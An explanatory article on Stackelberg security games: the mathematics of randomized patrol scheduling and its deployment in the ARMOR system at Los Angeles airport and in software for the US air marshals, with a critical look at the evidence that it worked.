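# Stackelberg security games for airports, ports and coast guard patrols

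## The game between a patrol and an attacker who watches it

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards to protect every place at once, and an attacker, who studies the guards' habits before choosing where to strike. Targets are the places that could be attacked, such as an airport terminal, a flight, a pier or a server. A resource is one unit of protection that can be in only one place at a time, such as a dog team, an air marshal or a boat. Solving the game yields a weighted random schedule, which gives each target a certain probability of being guarded. A computer uses these probabilities to draw the actual roster each day. Los Angeles airport police have scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols this way since August 2007, with a program called ARMOR. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted software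 built on the same model.

Stackelberg games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Inspection games, a related family of models for arms inspectors and border patrols, applied the idea to security. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how to compute the best random strategy for the player who moves first. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) defined the class of games now called "security games".

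### Why the schedule has to be random, and unevenly so

If a defender cannot cover every target at once and patrols on a fixed timetable, an attacker who watches for long enough can learn when each target is unguarded. James Butts, then a senior law enforcement official for Los Angeles airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) that terrorists can watch a target for 18 to 36 months, looking for patterns. That figure is his estimate, but an attacker could learn a fixed timetable in much less time.

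Shuffling the roster by hand is a weak remedy because people are poor at producing random sequences. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce random series, and almost every experimenter had found systematic departures from chance. The most common was too much alternation, with people repeating a choice less often than chance would produce. The experiments disagreed on the details, and their methods differed too much for Wagenaar to combine the results. The one experimenter who judged his subjects good randomizers had them stamp symbols on cards, a task in which boredom encourages people to keep using the same stamp and may have cancelled the usual bias. *Not That Bad After All*, a later study of 398 people doing coin-tossing tasks, found the same over-alternation, along with totals too close to fifty-fifty.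 The suggested cause was the limited span of short-term memory.

None of those tasks involved police rosters, but the same bias would make a patrol easier to predict. Suppose a dispatcher guards two equally valuable gates half the time each, but switches gates on 60% of days because repeats feel wrong. An attacker who sees the patrol at the north gate today can attack that gate tomorrow with a 40% chance of meeting the patrol, instead of 50%, even though the dispatcher covers both gates equally overall.

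The simplest random schedule a computer can draw is a uniform one, which picks every option with equal probability. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, object that such a schedule assigns scarce guards to targets that hardly matter. They also find weighting the draw by each target's value inadequate, because an intelligent attacker will learn the weights and adjust to them. The defender therefore has to account for the attacker's response when choosing the probabilities.

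### What commitment is worth

A defender can benefit when the attacker knows the probabilities. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) shows why with a small table. (The table doesn't use quantal response, which is a model of an attacker who makes mistakes.) A leader chooses a or b, and a follower chooses c or d. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, where a payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for one player.

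| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should play a, which gives a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does (3 against 2, or 5 against 4). The follower can work this out and plays c, so the leader gets 3.

If the leader commits to b before the follower moves, the follower's best response, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff against what the other player does, is d. The leader then gets 4, which is more than it would get without committing, even though a gives it a higher payoff than b in every column. A promise to play b would not be enough. If the follower believed it and played d, the leader would be tempted to switch to a and get 5. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses a similar table to show that the follower would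 foresee this temptation and ignore the announcement.

The leader can do better than 4 by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, and the follower knows this but must move before the coin lands. The follower averages 0.5 from playing c and 1 from playing d, so it plays d and the leader averages 4.5.

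Let p be the probability that the leader plays a. For each possible reply by the follower, the method of Conitzer and Sandholm finds the leader's best p among those that make this reply the follower's best response. It then keeps the result that is better for the leader.

- The follower earns p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so c is a best response when p is at least 2/3. The leader then gets 2 + p, which is at most 3.
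- The reply d is a best response when p is at most 2/3. The leader then gets 4 + p, which reaches 4.67 at p = 2/3.

So the leader should play *a* two-thirds of the time. Each of the two steps is a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly even when the table has thousands of rows.

At exactly two-thirds, though, the follower is indifferent between c and d. If the follower picks c, the leader gets 2.67 instead of 4.67. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which the deployed systems use, is the leader's best commitment on the assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The usual defence of this assumption is that the leader can give the follower a strict reason to choose d by giving up very little. Playing a with probability 0.66 makes d better for the follower (0.68 against 0.66) and lowers the leader's payoff by less than a hundredth of a point.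 This defence is weaker than it looks, since *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all games, a best commitment that requires mixing leaves the follower a reply that harms the leader without lowering the follower's own payoff.

The advantage of mixing depends on the follower knowing the probabilities but not which action was drawn. If the follower could see the action, the two-thirds mixture would earn the leader 3 on two days out of three and 4 on the other. That averages 3.33, which is worse than committing to b. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows more generally, for monitors on a network, that no mixture can beat the best fixed configuration if the attacker sees the current one.

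A police force has no contract with its attackers that binds it to a patrol strategy. The standard reason for assuming it can still commit to one, which *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) sets out, is reputation. The force patrols day after day, so an attacker who watches can learn the long-run patrol frequencies and rely on them. This argument fails for attackers who have not watched and for security measures that outsiders cannot see.

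Commitment does not hurt the leader, provided that the leader can randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to "rock" will lose, but one who commits to playing each move with probability one-third does no worse than without commitment. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed that, across two-player games, the leader's payoffs are at least as high as in the equilibria of the game without commitment.

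### Coverage, and when an attack stops being worth it

In a security game the defender's mixed strategy boils down to one number per target. This is the coverage, c: the probability that a resource is at the target when the attack comes. Let R be what the attacker gains from a target with no guard, and P the penalty for running into one. The attacker's expected payoff from striking is

(1 − c)R − cP.

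It falls steadily as coverage rises, and it reaches zero at

c = R / (R + P).

The deterrence threshold is the probability of a guard being present above which an attacker does better to stay at home and get nothing. Jain and colleagues give a sample target where an attack is worth 30 to the attacker with no guard present and −10 with one, so the threshold is 30/40, or 75%. Tripling the penalty to 30 would lower it to 50%. With no penalty, the threshold is 100%, so only a permanent guard deters an attack.

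The defender's expected payoff has the same form, c times the payoff with a guard present plus (1 − c) times the payoff without one. For the sample target those payoffs are 5 and −20, so at 75% coverage the defender still expects to lose 1.25 from an attack. The defender and the attacker can break even at different levels of coverage.

Two assumptions simplify the model. First, guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker if the attacker strikes that target. Second, payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is guarded. If the attacker bombs terminal 1, for example, the payoffs are the same whether the dog team was in terminal 2 or terminal 3.

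*Stackelberg Security Games*, a 2018 survey of the field by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, gives a small example with four targets and two resources. The attacker's gains are 1, 2, 4 and 10, and the penalties are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The thresholds are therefore 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 2, so two resources are enough to hold every target at its threshold. That coverage is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The attacker's expected payoff is zero at every target, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one to another. The defender loses 0.5 on average from an attack on the first target and 4.67 from an attack on the fourth, and the equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses the first.

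### Three targets and one patrol

The tie-breaking problem disappears in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. In one example, there is one patrol and three targets worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker, who faces no penalty for failure. The defender wants to make the attacker's best option worth as little as possible.

| Schedule | Coverage of the three targets | Attacker's expected gain at each | Attacker's best |
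|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.67, 4.00, 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Always guard the first | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 2 | 6 |
| In proportion to value | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 4.44, 4.00, 1.78 | 4.44 |
| Equilibrium | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75, 3.75, 2 | 3.75 |
| Equilibrium, two patrols | 0.87, 0.78, 0.35 | 1.30, 1.30, 1.30 | 1.30 |

The uniform schedule does worse than a patrol that never moves, because randomness alone doesn't help and the schedule spends a third of the patrol's time on a target that an attacker would ignore. Weighting the schedule by target value recovers most of the loss, but it still leaves the first target more attractive to an attacker than the second and wastes 11% of the patrol's time on the third.

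To find the equilibrium, the defender first adds coverage to the first target alone. At 40% coverage, the attacker's expected gain there has dropped from 10 to 6, the same as at the unguarded second target. The defender then raises both coverages together, keeping the two gains equal, until all the patrol's time is allocated. If v is the common gain, the coverages are 1 − v/10 and 1 − v/6. They must add up to 1, so v = 3.75. The third target gets no coverage because the attacker would gain only 2 there, and guarding it would take time away from a target the attacker wants more.

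A second patrol adds coverage and lowers the common gain further. Once the gain falls to 2, the third target is as tempting as the others and starts to receive coverage too. The gain stops falling at about 1.30. The two patrols have to be in different places, so the computer now draws a pair of targets each day: those worth 10 and 6 on 65% of days, those worth 10 and 2 on 22%, and those worth 6 and 2 on 13%. These frequencies reproduce the coverages in the table.

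### When the attacker cannot see the patrols

Some attackers do not watch the patrols, or learn little from watching because the officers are in plain clothes. The defender's commitment cannot influence an attacker who does not observe it. For such cases, *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) recommends the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's and neither moves first. In the Coast Guard paper's table, the leader got 3 from simultaneous play and up to 4.67 from commitment, a large difference. A police force that does not know whether anyone is watching would therefore seem to face a dilemma over which solution to use.

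In many security games, the defender can play the Stackelberg schedule without knowing whether the attacker has seen it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011) that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy whenever a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of that group. A dog team that visits one terminal at a time trivially meets this condition, and port patrols meet it too. The defender also can't pick the wrong Nash equilibrium, because each of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

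The proof that the defender's Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies uses the fact that, in a security game, the Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best expected payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy did not do this. The defender could then guard all of the attacker's favourite targets somewhat more heavily, trimming coverage where necessary so that they remained the favourites. More coverage of the target under attack always helps the defender, so the original strategy was not the best commitment. This trimming requires the freedom to leave targets out of a schedule.

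Air marshals lack that freedom, since a marshal who flies out must fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues show the problem this can cause with an example in which one resource protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. Attacking target 1 gives the attacker 5 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded, while attacking target 2 gives 4 if unguarded and 3 if guarded. The defender gets 9 from an unguarded attack on target 1 and 10 from a guarded one, but −3 and −2 from the same attacks on target 2. A defender who can commit guards targets 1 and 2 half the time. Both are then worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by attacking target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the patrol, the defender gains nothing by guarding 3 and 4, and so always guards 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

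The example is contrived. Korzhyk and colleagues tested randomly generated games and found that such conflicts were extremely rare when the attacker could strike only one target. When the attacker could strike several at once, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large share of games.

Assuming that the attacker watches the patrol has another advantage for the modeller, because an attacker who has seen the coverage can respond without knowing the defender's payoffs. If the attacker has seen nothing, the modeller must make the strong assumption that the attacker can work out what the defender values and guess the coverage from that.

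### A guarantee against any attacker

In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg and Nash solutions always agree, and they limit what any attacker can expect to gain, a guarantee that goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. With coverage of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, no attacker can expect more than 3.75, however skilled or well informed, because none of the three targets above offers more. A less able attacker may do worse, and one who picks among the targets with equal probability averages 3.17. Ties are harmless as well, because two options that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so Bulinski and colleagues count every zero-sum equilibrium as stable.

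An attacker who strikes the first target with probability 0.375 and the second with probability 0.625 averages at least 3.75 wherever the patrol goes, so the defender cannot expect to lose less than that against a good opponent.

The promise concerns averages. On a bad day the defender loses the full 10. It also holds only for the game as written down, and small changes to the example show how much rides on that:

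- If there is a fourth target worth 8 that nobody listed, the attacker gets 8.
- If the third target is really worth 5, the attacker gets 5.
- If the day's draw leaks, the attacker strikes whichever big target is empty and averages 7.5, more than against a patrol that never moves.
- If the attacker can strike all three targets at once, the expected loss is 9.5.

Real conflicts may not be zero-sum. An attacker who fails may still value the publicity, as Jain and colleagues point out, and may care about the cost of mounting an attack, which does not matter to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues describe the deployed games as not zero-sum, though *The Mysteries of Security Games* later classifies some deployed systems as zero-sum. When a game is not zero-sum, limiting the attacker's gain does not guarantee a small loss for the defender. In the survey's four-target example, the defender's expected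 loss ranged from 0.5 to 4.67 even though the attacker's expected gain was zero.

A defender who distrusts all estimates of what the attacker wants can get the guarantee back by solving the game as if the attacker's only aim were to harm the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one resource and three targets that appeal equally to the attacker. Stopping an attack is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender at the first, second and third targets respectively, and a successful attack is worth zero at any of them. The schedule that minimizes the attacker's gain covers each target a third of the time. It earns the defender 1 if the attacker chooses the third target, but only 0.33 if the attacker chooses the first. Covering the targets 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time earns 0.55 whichever one is attacked. The cautious defender gives up the chance of earning 1, but needs to be right only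 about the list of targets and the defender's own payoffs.

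## Police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR, the program that the Los Angeles airport police adopted in 2007, does not take this cautious route. It relies on estimates of what several kinds of attacker want. Milind Tambe's group of computer scientists at the University of Southern California built it, and the name stands for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes. The police began scheduling their road checkpoints with it in August 2007 and their dog patrols inside the terminals that November. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, believe it was the first working use of game theory to recommend day-to-day security measures. (Tambe is one of them.)

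### The routine before ARMOR

The airport handled 60 to 70 million passengers a year, and police had already arrested several people for plotting to attack it. Officers at a road checkpoint watch the cars driving in and search any that look suspicious, but the police did not have enough officers to cover every road all the time. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that they had previously staffed one checkpoint a day, all day, choosing the location from a fixed, repeating list (checkpoint 2, then 3, then 1, and so on). The order did not depend on which roads led to the most important parts of the airport. An observer who noted the locations until the list repeated could have predicted the checkpoint for any later date.

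Once ARMOR was in use, the police moved the checkpoints during the day and ran several instead of one. A larger security budget paid for the extra checkpoints. Any comparison of the airport before and after August 2007 therefore mixes the effects of better scheduling and more checkpoints.

### Payoffs and attacker types

In the checkpoint game, the police choose a set of roads and the attacker chooses one road or stays away. According to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, published by Pita, Jain and colleagues in 2009, the payoffs depend on the damage an attack via each road could do, the attacker's capabilities, and the chance that officers at a checkpoint would catch the attacker. That chance falls as traffic grows because a suspicious car is harder to spot on a busy road. The police therefore also supply traffic figures.

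The researchers got the payoffs by questioning security experts. According to Perrault and colleagues, the experts ultimately based the numbers on how many people an attack might kill, and the researchers received detailed data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times of day. The defender's payoffs therefore have a reasonable basis, but the attacker's are less reliable because they are a guess at what a stranger would gain from an attack or lose by being caught.

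To avoid relying on one such guess, ARMOR allows for several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and probability. This makes the model a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender knows how likely each type is but not which one it will face. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist who could do great damage and an 80% chance of an amateur. Smugglers and petty criminals can also be types. The real number of types was secret, although *Deployed ARMOR Protection* had reported a year earlier that the police considered four necessary.

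### From probabilities to a roster

The police enter into ARMOR how many checkpoints they can staff, how long each time slot lasts and how many days to schedule. ARMOR then builds and solves a separate game for each slot. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where A and B are highly valuable and C is not. A likely solution is to guard A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B are then each covered 85% of the time, and C 30%. ARMOR picks a pair at random with these odds and shows it to an officer as the proposal for that slot.

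Officers can change ARMOR's schedule by requiring a checkpoint at a particular time, forbidding one, or asking for at least one within a group of slots. The police may have intelligence that the software lacks. If an officer forbids C in the example, A and B get the checkpoints with certainty. Doing this once does little harm, but an officer who did it every Friday would make Fridays predictable. ARMOR displays a warning when someone forces a combination that had little or no chance of being selected, or forbids one that had a very high chance, but it does not block the change. The researchers left subtler kinds of interference for later work.

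Taylor and colleagues report that officers did not change the recommended schedules in practice, and they interpret this as a sign of confidence. Officers may also have accepted the schedules because this was less work. They liked the first dog schedules less because these prescribed the patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser version that let them respond to events.

### How DOBSS finds the probabilities

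ARMOR solves the game with an algorithm called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues derive step by step in *Playing Games for Security* (2008). Conitzer and Sandholm's method solves a separate linear program for each reply the attacker could make, whereas DOBSS solves a single, harder program in which the attacker's reply is one of the unknowns.

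Suppose first that there is only one attacker type. Let xᵢ be the probability that the police take action i, such as putting checkpoints on roads A and B. Let qⱼ be 1 if the attacker chooses target j and 0 if not. Dᵢⱼ and Aᵢⱼ are the payoffs to the defender and the attacker when the police take action i and the attacker chooses j. The attacker's best expected payoff is v, and M is some very large number. DOBSS looks for the values of x, q and v that maximise the defender's expected payoff,

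Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ qⱼ,

subject to three constraints:

1. Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Σⱼ qⱼ = 1, with every qⱼ equal to 0 or 1.
3. 0 ≤ v − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − qⱼ)M, for every target j.

Constraint 1 makes the x values a proper mixed strategy. Constraint 2 makes the attacker choose exactly one target. This restriction loses no generality, because every target in a best-response random mixture is itself a best response.

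Constraint 3 makes that choice a best response. The sum in the middle is the attacker's expected payoff from target j. The left-hand inequality requires v to be at least as large as this payoff for every target. For targets the attacker does not choose, qⱼ is 0 and M is large enough that the right-hand inequality always holds. For the chosen target, qⱼ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so v cannot exceed the expected payoff from that target. Both inequalities can therefore hold only if the chosen target gives the attacker the highest expected payoff.

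For example, in the coin toss from the Coast Guard paper's table, the follower expects 0.5 from *c* and 1 from *d*, so *v* must be at least 1. Setting the reply to *c* would limit *v* to at most 0.5, so only *d* is allowed. When the leader plays *a* two-thirds of the time, *c* and *d* are equally good for the follower and both satisfy the constraints. DOBSS then selects *d* because it gives the leader a higher payoff. The program therefore builds in the assumption that attackers break ties in the defender's favour.

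The objective still multiplies two unknowns, xᵢ and qⱼ, so DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, zᵢⱼ. Since each qⱼ is 0 or 1, the z values form a table with the defender's probabilities in the chosen target's column and zeros everywhere else. A few linear constraints can enforce that pattern. Standard software can solve the resulting mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

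With several attacker types, each type has its own payoffs, q and v, and the objective weights the defender's payoff against each type by that type's probability. The x values are the same for all types because the police have to choose a schedule without knowing which type they will face.

Earlier methods handled types by merging them into one composite attacker, which is called the Harsanyi transformation. Each action of the composite attacker is a plan that gives one action for every type, such as "the terrorist attacks terminal 3, the smuggler attacks terminal 5, and the amateur attacks terminal 1". With k actions per type and n types, there are kⁿ plans. Eight actions and four types give 4,096 plans, and Conitzer and Sandholm's method solves a linear program for each, whereas DOBSS solves a single program with 32 yes-or-no variables, eight for each type.

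Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this shortcut gives the same answer. Once the defender's probabilities are fixed, the smuggler's actions don't change what the terrorist can gain. The composite attacker's best plan is therefore for each type to play its own best response, and the defender's payoff against that plan is the weighted average of the payoffs against the individual types.

The shortcut keeps the program from growing exponentially in size, but DOBSS can still take exponentially long to solve it. Conitzer and Sandholm had shown that the problem with several attacker types is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. DOBSS was fast enough for the games that the airport needed. The largest was for dog patrols, with 784 possible actions for the police and eight for each attacker type. Pita and colleagues timed DOBSS and the older method on seven such games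 from one week of patrols. DOBSS solved them with four attacker types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve them with more than two types within the 20-minute limit.

The attacker's eight actions differ between the two deployment papers. They are eight terminals in the 2009 paper, but seven terminals plus the option of not attacking in the 2008 paper by Pita and colleagues. The difference matters because an attacker can be deterred only if not attacking is an option.

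### Comparisons with a uniform schedule

Pita and colleagues calculated the police's expected reward under ARMOR's schedule and under a uniform random schedule, assuming that one of two types of attacker made a best response to each. With one checkpoint, a 10% chance of the first type and a 90% chance of the second, the expected reward was −1.72 for ARMOR's schedule and −2.112 for the uniform one. ARMOR's schedule did better for every mix of the two types. The gap was wider for dog patrols. On one Friday, six dog teams on a uniform schedule scored −1.47, while ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37 with three teams, 3.50 with five and 4.50 with six.

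With equal numbers of checkpoints or dogs, ARMOR could not have scored worse than the uniform schedule. That schedule is one of the mixed strategies DOBSS chooses among, and DOBSS picks the best one under the same payoffs and attacker model that the comparison uses for scoring. The comparison does show the size of ARMOR's advantage, provided the experts got the payoffs right. ARMOR's better result with three teams than the uniform schedule's with six is more interesting because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it, but it also depends on those payoffs.

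The comparison also uses the uniform schedule as its baseline instead of the rotation that ARMOR replaced. An attacker who had worked out that rotation could have avoided the checkpoint every time, so in this respect the comparison understates the improvement.

The software's schedule scored the same as the other schedule when there were two or three checkpoints and the second attacker type was the only one. That many checkpoints were enough to make this attacker prefer to stay away, so weighting them by value added nothing.

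Because the payoffs are estimates, it matters how much the schedule would change if they were wrong. Pita and colleagues found that the probabilities for two checkpoints did not change when the chance of meeting either attacker type varied between 10% and 90%. When Taylor and colleagues multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the schedules for one and three checkpoints did not change, and the schedule for two changed only slightly.

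These tests are mild, because multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the targets, and neither test changed any attacker type's preferences. A mistake about one target can do more damage, as in the three-target example above, where a single wrong value raised the attacker's expected gain from 3.75 to 5. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary errors in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

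They also tested the assumption about ties in the dog-patrol game. The defender's payoff was nearly the same whether a simulated attacker broke ties in the defender's favour, at random or against the defender. The assumption held up less well when people played the attacker.

### Students against pirates

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports on 218 people who played 2,960 rounds of a treasure-hunting game modelled on the airport. Pirates guarded three of eight doors, and the player tried to steal treasure from an unguarded door. The pirates represented dog teams and the doors represented terminals. The screen showed what each door was worth to both sides. Some players had no information about where the pirates usually stood, others saw 5 or 20 of their earlier placements, and others saw the exact probability of a pirate at each door. The players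 in the main experiment, engineering students at the University of Southern California, started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point. The researchers used four sets of payoffs and had 40 people play each version of the game.

Taylor and colleagues describe the laboratory games as a success, with ARMOR's schedules beating a uniform schedule under every condition. The 2010 paper adds a tougher comparison, the maximin schedule, which is the cautious strategy described at the end of the previous section.

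In the first set of payoffs, when players knew the exact probabilities, the pirates averaged −2.19 under the DOBSS schedule, compared with the 0.39 that DOBSS had predicted. The maximin schedule guaranteed them an expected payoff of at least −1.63 whichever door the player chose.

DOBSS did poorly because it assumed that the player would break ties by choosing the door that was best for the pirates. Against its schedule, six of the eight doors were worth about 1.4 points to the player, so a perfectly rational player had almost no reason to prefer one of the six to another. For the pirates, the same six doors ranged from 0.39 down to −4.57. Only 12.5% of players chose the door that DOBSS assumed they would, the same share as if they had picked one of the eight doors at random.

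The experiment was designed to be a hard test of DOBSS. The researchers chose three of the four sets of payoffs partly because the defender would lose a lot if players departed slightly from the predicted choice. In the third set, where such departures harmed the defender least, DOBSS beat all the other schedules in the main experiment when players knew the probabilities. In the fourth, which was zero-sum, DOBSS and maximin gave the same schedule, as theory predicts. Students playing for small sums may not choose as terrorists do. Still, the games are the only evidence on ARMOR's schedules in which real people tried to beat them, and they suggest that its tie-breaking assumption is risky.

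Pita and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and proposed a replacement called COBRA. COBRA protects against every choice within a set margin (2.5 points in the experiments) of the attacker's best, and assumes that attackers who have seen few patrols expect the guards to be spread evenly. With the first set of payoffs, one version of COBRA averaged −0.33 against players who knew the probabilities. The researchers suggested that such methods could improve security at the airport, where DOBSS had by then been running for almost three years.

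### Guns, arrests and expert opinion

There is little evidence from the airport itself. Pita and colleagues reported how often officers used each of five checkpoints during one fixed shift over two weeks. Checkpoint 2 received about 5% of placements in the first week and 24% in the second, while checkpoint 4 went from none to 14%. The roster clearly varied, but there were only 21 placements a week, too few to show whether officers were following the intended probabilities.

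Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 in which officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms. A car stopped on 9 January contained 16 handguns, four rifles, an assault rifle and another pistol. Three of the seven stops ended without an arrest. The researchers call the data inconclusive but encouraging, and say the police appear to be catching potential attackers "at a high rate".

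A list of seven stops doesn't show how often the checkpoints caught armed drivers. Calculating that would require the number of cars officers searched and an estimate of how many armed drivers got through, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that nobody knows how many did. Crediting ARMOR would also require knowing how many guns officers found in a typical month under the old rotation. A gun in a car also doesn't mean that the driver planned to attack the airport.

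Perrault and colleagues say that police seized significantly more guns and drugs after ARMOR was introduced, but they give no figures, and the larger budget is an obvious alternative explanation. If the police went from one checkpoint to three, they could expect roughly three times as many seizures even if they placed the checkpoints no better than before.

The experts who reviewed ARMOR praised it. James Butts said the random checkpoints make "travelers safer", and Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. In their study, Israeli transport security specialists called it a key component of the airport's defences. Their assessment carries more weight because Butts and Southers were judging a system that their own force had adopted. Taylor and colleagues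 argue that such reviewers would probably notice an obvious flaw, which seems right, but concede that expert opinions are of little use for quantifying the benefit.

### Why deterrence is so hard to measure

If ARMOR works as intended, much of its benefit comes from deterring attacks. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how many attackers gave up because of the security, which nobody can observe. Switching the system on and off on different days would allow a comparison, but they call this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

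Counting attacks does not help much either, because they are so rare. If an airport suffers one attack a decade on average, at random times, its chance of a decade without any is about 37%. Software that halved the risk would raise that chance to about 61%. Neither a decade without attacks nor a single attack is therefore strong evidence about whether the software works.

Seizures are more common but ambiguous, since a supporter of the system could claim either a rise or a fall as a success. Officers may find more guns because the checkpoints are better placed, or fewer because people have stopped bringing guns to the airport.

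Taylor and colleagues count it as successful deterrence when an attacker gives up on the airport and strikes somewhere else, because the airport police have only the airport to protect. The city or the country might gain nothing from this. Some attackers will also strike whatever the risk. The researchers suggest modelling them with a large penalty for not attacking, so even a high chance of meeting a guard may not deter them.

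Their paper sorts the possible tests of a security system into six kinds, from mathematical analysis, which is cheap and precise but depends on its assumptions, to live trials, which are realistic but expensive and hard to repeat. For ARMOR they found five gaps:

- Nobody had worked out the full cost of using ARMOR, including any extra queues for travellers, or measured how much staff time it saved.
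- No "red team" of security experts had planned or simulated attacks on the airport. Such exercises are costly, need the airport's approval and can endanger the people taking part if the guards do not know about them.
- Nobody had compared the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints over time with the number stopped by other methods.
- Nobody had built a detailed computer simulation of the airport to check the game's assumptions and the experts' payoffs.
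- The model gave attackers no targets other than the airport, so it could not show where deterred attackers might go.

Comparing suspects stopped at checkpoints with those stopped by other methods would have been the easiest way to get real evidence. If checkpoint stops rose after August 2007 while other stops stayed level, the new checkpoint strategy would be the likely cause. But researchers could not see the arrest figures, which the authorities considered sensitive. Even with the figures, they would have had to correct for the extra checkpoints. A controlled field trial was not possible until later work on the Los Angeles Metro, where fare evasion is common enough to count.

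### Ten years of use, and the Terminal 3 shooting

Perrault and colleagues report that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years because of their internal evaluations, which would mean until about 2017. They describe the air marshals' software as still in use in 2020 but don't say the same of ARMOR, so the airport had probably stopped using it by then.

On 1 November 2013 a gunman in the airport's Terminal 3 killed Gerardo Hernandez, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screening officer, and wounded three other people. Associated Press (2014) reported that the police had decided months earlier to have officers roam the terminals instead of standing at the passenger screening points. The two armed officers assigned to the terminal were outside it on breaks when the shooting began. The breaks were unauthorized, according to WTOP's *Los Angeles airport shooting lessons linger* (2014).

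The official reviews that followed the shooting treated scheduling mainly as a choice between fixed posts and roaming patrols. The Hill (2014) reported that the TSA recommended more officers at screening points and ticket counters at peak times. The same proposal took up much of a congressional hearing at the airport, according to *LAX shooting hearing focuses on increasing armed patrols* (2014), a page from Representative Maxine Waters's office. The airport's own review, by contrast, was a study of the response to the shooting and the recovery afterwards, according to Los Angeles World Airports' *Officials Release Report on Response, Recovery Efforts of November 1 Active-Shooter Incident* (2014).

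The published accounts of ARMOR cover road checkpoints and dog teams, not the officers assigned to each terminal, so the shooting did not test its schedules. It does show that ARMOR, like any scheduling program, depends on officers being where the roster puts them. If they leave, coverage drops to zero, no matter how carefully the program chose the probabilities.

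## Air marshals and security at more than 400 airports

The Los Angeles police had 784 ways to assign their dog teams, few enough for ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, to list them all. Two US national agencies had far larger assignment problems. The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed, undercover officers on airliners, and US airlines operate about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day. The TSA is responsible for security at more than 400 airports. Tambe's group built IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) for the marshals and GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) for the TSA. IRIS went into limited use in 2009. GUARDS was still being tested in 2012.

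### Scheduling marshals with IRIS

Marshals fly trips that bring them back to their home city, and IRIS schedules only the simplest of these, one international flight out and one back. The service enters the number of marshals at each of its offices and the trips they can legally fly. IRIS then computes the coverage of each flight and draws a roster.

The model needs four payoffs for each flight, one for the defender and one for the attacker, both with and without a marshal on board. In a test by Jain and colleagues on one week of real flights, the service's experts would have had to enter 10,284 numbers for 2,571 flights. With IRIS, they instead assign values to attributes that many flights share, and a formula turns these into payoffs. That took 114 entries, and the number stays the same however many flights there are. The formula is secret, but the researchers suggest that passenger numbers,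 the countries a flight serves and the population beneath its route could all matter. Officers can still change the payoffs of a single flight if they have intelligence about it. However, one misjudged attribute distorts the payoffs of every flight that shares it.
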